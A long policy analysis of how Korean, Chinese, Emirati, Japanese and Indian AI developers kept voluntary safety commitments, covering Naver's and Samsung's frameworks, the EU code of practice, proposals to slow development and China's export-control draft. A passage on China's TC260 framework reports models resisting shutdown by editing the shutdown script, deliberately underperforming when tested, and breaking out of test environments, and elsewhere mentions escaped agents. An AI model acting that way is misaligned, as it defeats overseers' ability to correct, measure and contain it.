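- General purpose, low need: release the system and monitor it.
- General purpose, high need: withhold it until further safeguards are in place.
- Special purpose, low need: open it only to authorised users.
- Special purpose, high need: do not deploy it.

The last of these is a real condition for halting deployment, but Naver doesn't specify what test result would put a system in that category. Similarly, the sixfold rule specifies when staff examine a model but not what they would have to find before stopping. This is why METR could credit Naver with halting conditions while finding no capability thresholds.

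The quarterly reviews may also never have applied to Naver's own models. Elsewhere in the document, Naver describes its Korean language model as "hyperscale", the level with no review cycle, though it may not have used the word in the same sense both times.

There is little sign that Naver has applied the framework to its later models. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils Reasoning Model 'HyperCLOVA X THINK' with Enhanced Language Capabilities* reports that when Naver announced the model in June 2025, it released a technical report on the model's architecture and performance and said it planned to open-source it. Coverage of the models Naver launched that December also focused on benchmark scores. It is unclear whether Naver has published the results of any quarterly review, though it may have run the reviews privately.

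Market access is a plausible reason Naver wrote the framework so early. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* had the additional headline "Targeting Global Market with Safe AI". Naver also wants to help other countries build "sovereign AI", meaning models in their own languages that reflect local conditions, and it proposes in the framework to develop safety tests with those countries. A foreign government choosing a partner for such a project would care how that partner manages risk.

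### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung announced its *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, meeting the Paris deadline, but the document covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. Samsung's staff test models against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, compare them with other models, and attack them in an isolated environment to find weaknesses. If they find any, the developers consider retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators plan another test. The framework contains no thresholds for severe risk and no conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment.

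These precautions are sensible for a phone or a refrigerator, but they are not what Samsung promised in Seoul. Samsung reports test results to its own developers and has no provision for publishing results on individual models.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, presents the framework as fulfilling the company's commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the pledge with the Paris deadline. The names are easy to confuse, so this may be a mistake. Or Samsung may never have thought of itself as a frontier developer, and signed the Commitments because a summit in Seoul needed prominent Korean names. That would be a pure case of the host-support explanation, though one web page is slim evidence for it.

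### How far the AI Basic Act explains Naver's second framework

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, nineteen months after Naver's first framework and about eleven months after Samsung's. The Act is a poor explanation for Naver's first framework, even though companies prepare for laws in advance. Naver did not mention Korean legislation there, but wrote about keeping up with the global discussion of AI safety and named international bodies it hoped to work with.

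The Act influenced the replacement much more. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, names the Act as one of three changes that led to the revision. It also uses the Act's category of "High-Impact AI", which covers AI used in high-risk areas, to decide which services need the most attention. If such a service could seriously affect people, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps testing it afterwards.

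| | Version of June 2024 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI models | Services built from one or more models |
| Harms covered | Loss of human control; misuse such as biochemical weapons | Threats to life and safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
| When to assess | Every three months for frontier AI, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, depending on the service's field, reach and likely impact |
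| Limit on release | "Do not deploy" for special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails | The service must meet Naver's safety standards, which the document leaves undefined |

Naver has given the new version more organisational support. In March 2026 it created an AI Safety Center, which guides the teams that run its services. Its board has the final say, and the company publishes progress reports on its safety work. One would expect this of a company that makes an earlier promise part of its legal compliance, and it contradicts the prediction that effort fades after the summit.

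But the Act cannot explain why Naver dropped its reviews of models, because a company can assess its high-impact services and still check whether its models could help with biological weapons. Naver says it has to consider the whole service because its products now combine several models, some from outside the company. That is a good reason to add a review of services but a weaker reason to drop reviews of models, since Naver still develops its own.

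Naver's written commitments on severe risk lasted about two years, and a change of audience seems to explain their removal better than a wish to save effort. If Naver's models were too far behind the frontier to trigger the old reviews, keeping the clause would have required almost no work. In 2024 Naver was writing for a summit audience that wanted to hear about loss of control. By 2026 the summits had moved on to other topics, and a Korean law had created new duties. Naver might also have sincerely decided that a shopping assistant poses more immediate dangers than human disempowerment.

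### Whether Japanese and Indian companies kept going

Of the nine Japanese companies that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025, six (67 per cent) filed again in 2026: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not filed again by 30 November. The rate was similar among the other participants, ten of sixteen (63 per cent). Japan's share of the total fell mainly because more organisations from elsewhere joined.

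Japan's G7 presidency had ended more than a year before the first reports appeared, so these companies were doing more than helping with a summit. But the Japanese government continued to promote the scheme, and officials from the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office met participants in June 2025. The second report may also have been easier to write, since companies could reuse their earlier answers. The record therefore shows that the companies will keep up a modest effort while their government is interested, but not what they would do if it lost interest.

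It is too early to judge the Indian signatories in the same way, because their usage data is not due until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima scheme. By 30 November 2026, none of the four Indian signatories (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket) had filed a report there. The scheme's only Indian participant was Infosys, which is not on the New Delhi list.

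Five of the seven foreign signatories had filed in 2026, but four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also filed before the New Delhi summit, so the new pledge probably did not prompt them. The Indian developers may have fewer people to fill in questionnaires. A more direct test will be whether they publish usage data and multilingual results before the Geneva summit, which another government will host.

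## Commitments with a price: Europe's code of practice and the 2026 proposals to slow development

Companies in Japan, India and South Korea could join their governments' schemes by just signing a document or completing a questionnaire. If they joined because so little was required, fewer companies should sign commitments that demand more. Two commitments can be used to test this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the law behind it lets a regulator fine developers. In September 2026, the heads of American AI laboratories proposed that developers slow down and let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

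Non-Western developers have largely stayed out of Europe's code of practice, and Chinese officials rejected the American proposals to slow development. The burden of the commitments is only part of the reason. The EU's law binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and the American proposals came with a request to keep advanced chips from China.

### What the European code requires

The code helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU law whose rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) divides it into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

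The chapter overlaps with much of the Seoul commitments. According to *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, a signatory must write a safety framework and keep it up to date, identify the systemic risks of its models, and describe scenarios in which they could cause harm. Every signatory has to consider four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As in Seoul, each signatory sets its own limits and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

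The biggest difference from Seoul is that an official reads the documents. Signatories of the European code send their framework and a report on each model it covers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and they also report serious incidents to it. A signatory could not leave its framework unwritten for two years without hearing from anyone in authority, as Zhipu could after Seoul.

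In return, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has said it will check them more strictly.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over new models after one year and will gain them over older models after two, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a new model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require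 the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Zhipu's maximum fine would be €15 million, about a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

### Who signed the European code

In early September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had counted 26 first signatories a year earlier, so the start of enforcement had not brought many new signatories.

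No company on the list is recognisably Chinese, South Korean, Emirati, Japanese or Indian, although one or two of the smaller names are obscure. Bria AI, an image-generation company with Israeli roots, is arguably non-Western in purely geographic terms, but it is not one of the frontier developers the safety chapter is aimed at.

Nine of the thirteen Western companies on the Seoul list have signed the European safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. None of the seven non-Western companies has. Both groups have fewer signatories than they had at Seoul, as the low-cost explanation predicts, but the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance.

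This also seems at first to count against market access as a motive. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments to impress foreign customers should have found the European code more useful, because it comes from the regulator of a very large market and makes it easier to sell there. Zhipu in particular had an obvious reason to sign.

A company can want European customers and still refuse to sign the code. Meta, which does a great deal of business in Europe, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It can stay in the European market as long as it follows the Act, but it gave up the easier paperwork that signatories get. A Chinese developer could make the same choice.

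xAI signed only the safety chapter and chose to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright, which suggests that the safety chapter may not be what deters companies. Chinese developers may also find it difficult to document how they trained their models. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's outputs. A company facing such an accusation might not want to describe its training data to a regulator. It could still have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, but no Chinese company has.

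A second European code, on labelling AI-generated content, suggests that the burden of compliance doesn't fully explain the absence of Chinese developers. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, describes the code as open even to companies that the law's labelling duties don't bind. It requires no safety framework. About 190 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, including Meta, but China's model developers again stayed away, according to Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review. Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory that Zhang could name. China already requires developers to label AI-generated content, so this code should have been fairly easy for them to follow.

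Zhang's article points to two better explanations. One is that Chinese developers are winning European customers without signing anything. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building the Qwen models into its software for managing products. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to a DeepSeek model. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 also made European companies more nervous about relying on American suppliers. If customers choose Chinese models for their low prices and because nobody can switch them off, signing would do little to attract more of them.

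The other explanation is pressure from home. Zhang thinks a Chinese company that signs European codes to expand in Europe could run into Chinese limits on sending advanced model weights abroad. If it doesn't sign, it faces higher compliance costs in Europe and loses its say in how officials apply the rules.

The Act exempts open-weight models without systemic risk from some of its duties, but it does not exempt the most advanced ones. However, a fine is less of a threat to a developer with no staff or assets in Europe, and the Commission cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some Chinese developers may be waiting to see whether the AI Office tries to enforce the rules against them.

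It is harder to draw conclusions from the absence of Emirati and Korean companies. Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute may have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter, and Samsung can sell phones in Europe that run other companies' models. Signing the chapter would have required little of such companies and brought them little benefit.

### The proposal to slow down

The second commitment would have been much more burdensome. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Amodei also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies.

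Under the Seoul commitments, a developer has to stop only if its model reaches a threshold the developer chose. Amodei's proposal would slow a developer whether or not its model had failed a test. Embedded evaluators would also see things the company might prefer to leave out of a published report.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei also said that voluntary measures were not enough and proposed five principles for American law. These would, among other things, give embedded evaluators the same access as employees and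 let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model.

One of his principles would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The wait is meant to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement, from getting out of control. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

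Anthropic's delay is longer than the two weeks for which Zhipu held back GLM-5.3. It is a real sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei noted. But smaller experiments continued during the pause, so Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

### China's objection

China's foreign ministry rejected the September proposal within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes harsher criticism from two state newspapers. Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily compared it to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put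 brakes on AI development* reports China Daily's view that the American companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

The main complaint is well founded, although state newspapers have an interest in making it. In the September essay that called for laboratories to slow down, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He urged a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

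Anthropic had taken the same position in a policy essay about how the competition might look in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. People other than Chinese officials have noticed the pattern too. The technology news site The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

Even an equal slowdown would favour the leader. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the best American laboratory and everyone agrees to work at half speed. The Chinese developer would now need a year to reach its rival's current level, and longer if it also lost access to chips. It would give up its chance to catch up in exchange for a promise from companies that openly say they want to stay ahead.

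That is a good reason to refuse the terms, but the danger is still real. Amodei said that worldwide pacing would require cooperation with China, and the claim that American companies were only asking others to slow down became harder to defend once Anthropic had delayed its own model. But he also supported three bills to tighten chip exports in the November essay, which must have confirmed Chinese suspicions.

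By December, some of China's senior AI advisers were giving more detailed answers. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese AI strategy institute, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Both accounts are from *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

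### What the companies themselves think

Gao and Gong are advisers and academics, and the foreign ministry speaks for the government, so their views don't show whether a Chinese developer would accept a slowdown. The nearest thing to a company's view comes from a DeepSeek engineer who worked on its V4.1 models, though he was speaking for himself. According to NDTV Profit, he told Nikkei Asia that he rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His objection concerns who would control the technology and doesn't show whether he thinks it is dangerous.

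Chinese developers' conduct suggests little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in a single month after Amodei's appeal, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But most of those models must have been in training before he published it, so the releases were not really a reply to him. The companies also had investors to think about. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round.

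It is unclear where Emirati and Korean developers stand. Their governments belong to Pax Silica, so the demand for tighter chip controls on China threatens these developers much less. A slowdown could still hurt G42's data-centre business, but it could help Naver catch up.

We can infer little about a company's motives from its refusal of the proposal, because a sincerely worried developer might refuse these terms as readily as an indifferent one. The two would respond differently to a fairer offer, but nobody has made one.

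### Restraint that comes from the state

Two days after Amodei's first essay, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. The framework raises some of the same concerns as Amodei. It warns that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can predict and control. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the committee had published the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025.

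The framework describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script so they could continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 treats these as reported cases that developers should prepare for. It is also frank about the weaknesses of safeguards on open models, which is awkward because China's leading developers depend on open releases.

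But TC260 puts promoting innovation first and prefers controlled trials to a general slowdown. Its framework also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The foreign ministry shares this view. The framework is only guidance, so the binding limits in China's system have to come from other rules.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it asks of developers |
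|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents; leave final decisions to users |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 as guidance | Assess and reduce a long list of risks, including loss of control |
| National standard for agent safety | Being drafted; will be mandatory | Meet a minimum level of safety, not yet settled |
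| Export controls on advanced AI | Draft of 16 October 2026 | Keep some systems in China and obtain a licence to export others |

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters the agent standard would be the world's first mandatory one of its kind. China relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing, all of which leave the state in charge of the checking. It has not proposed embedding independent evaluators in companies, CNA reports.

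The Chinese government has already shown that it can slow companies down. In 2023 developers held back their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and many of the chatbots came out after the rules took effect that August. No voluntary pledge, Chinese or Western, is known to have delayed so many products at once. But the regulator was mainly concerned with content, and the delay ended once the regulatory paperwork was complete.

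#### The draft export controls

The October draft is the most interesting of the four measures because, unlike China's industry pledges, it contains thresholds. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes it in his newsletter, AI Under Heaven. The commerce and science ministries listed 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and sorted them into those that companies may not export and those they may export only with a licence.

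The banned group includes AI with very strong cyber abilities, such as a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, escaping from a test environment or copying itself. A frontier model needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its training took at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk
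- it ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard, for example for intelligence or use

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download would count as an export. For models in the licensed group, the ministries propose an "automatic licence", and a commerce ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and go ahead immediately. Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and that no procedure yet exists for technology. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through an app or online service without a licence.

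Colville thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases, since open models are an important part of its AI strategy. But the licence would also let it delay or block a release. The ban on strong cyber abilities could stop the open release of a model like GLM-5.3, depending on where officials set the benchmarks.

Like the conditions on G42's American chips, these rules control who gets the technology. A developer whose model escaped from test environments and crossed the Chinese threshold could still sell it to companies in Shanghai. A government worried mainly about the model itself would restrict its use at home too. The same draft bans exports of certain tools for detecting deepfakes, which suggests that its purpose isn't only to make the world safer.

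State rules make a company's motives harder to work out. A Chinese developer that holds back a model in 2027 may be worried about the model or waiting for a licence. A company that declines to sign a foreign pledge may still face tighter limits than one that signs.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel could matter if agents like OpenAI's escaped ones broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Beijing would need to know quickly that the breach was not a deliberate attack.

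Progress since then has been slow. VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and the two sides still relied on senior officials contacting each other. They had apparently not agreed on what counts as an incident. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said he expected the next meeting to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would have been the part of the talks closest to the Seoul commitments.

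Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

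In early December the status of both the channel and the dialogue was still unclear. Kanchwala reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far requires a developer in either country to test a model or delay one. If the two governments did agree on common tests, Chinese companies would have safety terms that their own government had helped to write, and they would find it much harder to justify refusing them as a defence against American dominance.

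## How well signatories have kept their promises, compared across countries

Publishing a safety framework is the Seoul promise that is easiest to check, and two of the seven non-Western signatories have done it, compared with ten of the thirteen Western ones. Six of those ten are leading American developers. Of the other seven Western signatories, four have published a framework, and their lead over the non-Western companies is too small to support a conclusion. Four of the six leading American developers have also weakened their promises to pause.

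### Which signatories published a framework

METR (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the month after the Paris deadline, and METR's December list named the same twelve. The deadline may have pushed some companies to publish, but no company that missed it published a framework later that year. The December list appears to be the latest complete one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu and the French developer Mistral still had no framework.

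| Signatories | Number | Published by December 2025 | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 | 6 | None |
| Other Western companies | 7 | 4 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| All Western | 13 | 10 (77%) | 3 |
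| All non-Western | 7 | 2 (29%) | 5 |

Some of these cases are borderline. IBM published only a summary of its approach, according to METR, and Samsung's framework covers AI on consumer devices. Naver counts as having published a framework, although its July 2026 revision dropped the parts about catastrophe. On a stricter count, G42 would be the only non-Western company with the kind of document it promised.

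If headquarters made no difference and the twelve companies that published were a random selection from the twenty, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 6 per cent of the time. That suggests headquarters may matter, but the figure would be 17 per cent if METR had accepted Samsung's framework.

The six leading American companies account for much of the gap. Four of the seven other Western companies published, compared with two of the seven non-Western ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time.

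The twenty companies are the whole list, not a sample, so we can be fairly sure what happened among them. Signing did not reliably lead to publication, and Chinese companies were not the only ones that failed to publish. The list is much less useful for explaining why some companies published and others did not. The non-Western signatories differ from the American leaders in size, in distance from the frontier and often in how they release their models, and seven companies are too few to separate these differences from nationality. The three Chinese companies also share a government and a regulator, so they may be closer to one observation than to three. And because the list covers only companies that agreed to sign, we cannot use it to judge whether Alibaba or DeepSeek would have kept the promise.

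### How well Western companies keep their promises

American developers' record on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House, is also mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies, nearly all of them American, on eight commitments, including red-teaming models, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on risks. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

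Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, though companies have some reason not to disclose their security measures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The six leaders, which all published Seoul frameworks, also had the six highest scores here, averaging 74 per cent. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. All sixteen companies are Western, so being Western cannot explain the gap. Besides having money, the six leaders belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments.

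Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments later signed the Seoul commitments too. The eight that published frameworks had averaged 68 per cent on their White House promises, while IBM and Inflection, which did not publish, had averaged 45 per cent. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that some companies are better than others at following through, or at documenting it.

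Companies that signed the White House commitments in the first round also did better, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises. Late signing doesn't explain the Chinese record in the same way. Of the four companies that joined the Seoul list late, the American ones, Nvidia and Magic, have published frameworks, while the Chinese ones, MiniMax and 01.AI, have not.

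A published framework may also contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores Anthropic's framework highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. On oversight, G42 scored 25 per cent for having a senior executive responsible for risk, the same as Microsoft and above the median of zero.

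A company with no framework would presumably score zero on this scale, not far below Cohere. The difference between publishing a framework and not publishing one is therefore smaller than it appears from METR's count.

#### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it cited collective action problems, meaning that one developer achieves little by stopping alone. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing a line that forces a decision.

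Anthropic says in its revised policy that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI has also left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But a company does not seem to be fully honouring the pledge if its promise to halt depends on its competitors.

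Counting published frameworks doesn't capture this change, because Anthropic still counts as having published one and Zhipu as having broken its promise to do so. Zhipu's breach is clearer, since there is no disputing whether a company published something by the date it promised, but Anthropic gave up the more important promise.

### Published safety results for Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at individual models instead of company policies. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result for that specific model, according to a Reuters report by Baptista, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Nine releases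 (1.1 per cent) had one at or before launch.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information that did not meet its definition.

Under that definition, a result could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A single toxicity score could be enough. But SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. For example, DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this statement gives no result that readers can connect to a particular model.

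SemiAnalysis was much stricter about matching results to models. When a developer published a result for its main model, SemiAnalysis gave it no credit for the other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Suppose one developer releases a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tests only the largest, while another releases a single model with one toxicity score. The first discloses results for 10 per cent of its models and the second for 100 per cent, although the first did more for safety. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count their versions differently.

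The total also includes 116 research models and models from as far back as 2021, when few people expected a language model to help with a cyberattack. Counting developers instead of models gives a less extreme result. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers, or 23 per cent, had published results of risk evaluations.

Seven of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, or their affiliates, signed the Chinese industry pledge in December 2024. The 3.6 per cent figure combines models from before and after the pledge, so it is not clear evidence of poor compliance with the pledge's transparency clause. A separate figure for 2025 and 2026 would be a better test of whether signing changed anything.

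SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they might also do badly if small or experimental releases counted as much as major ones. It would be fairer to compare only each company's most capable model from each year.

Another of the firm's findings avoids most of these problems. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul commitments. One full set of published tests for one model would change this finding. Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3 covered only cyberattacks.

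SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may have done such tests privately. Its count is good evidence that outside readers can learn little about Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that the developers do little testing.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of conduct. Its July 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing before release and whistleblower protection. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

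Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards but deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
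| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba score worst where the reviewers depend on company disclosures. They score best on current harms, where they tie for fourth place, ahead of Meta and xAI. The current harms grade depends mainly on how models perform on safety benchmarks, what incidents they have caused and how the company responded.

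The gap between these grades could mean that the two companies do more for safety than they publish, or that they have trained their models to refuse harmful requests but have not tested them for severe risks. The institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them, and it cannot verify what companies report.

Reviewers credited Alibaba with stronger benchmark results than they had expected, and with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Its Qwen and security teams both work on safety. Reviewers also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. They credited Zhipu with building some safety research into its products and guarding against threats from models it uses internally. The institute listed no progress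 for DeepSeek, xAI, or Mistral.

These improvements did not raise the Chinese companies' overall grades. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Zhipu has fallen from D to D-minus and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-minus. The Future of Life Institute noted in December that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk, but in July it still gave the company an F for existential safety. The July grades predate Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3, which might have helped.

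Part of the index favours companies that take part in schemes Western governments created or helped to shape. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators cover the Hiroshima reports, the EU code of practice and the Seoul commitments, but none specifically covers the Chinese pledge. Reviewers apparently gave some credit for the pledge anyway. They raised the scores of companies that had no framework but had signed "relevant safety commitments", and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments.

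The institute has tried to correct for this Western slant. It gives reviewers an account of Chinese regulation for each area, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The slant also cannot explain why Mistral came last, below all three Chinese companies. Mistral is based in France, signed the Seoul commitments on the first day and has signed the European code.

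### What low adherence reveals about motive

A company that meant what it signed can still do badly on all these measures, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how much it cares about safety.

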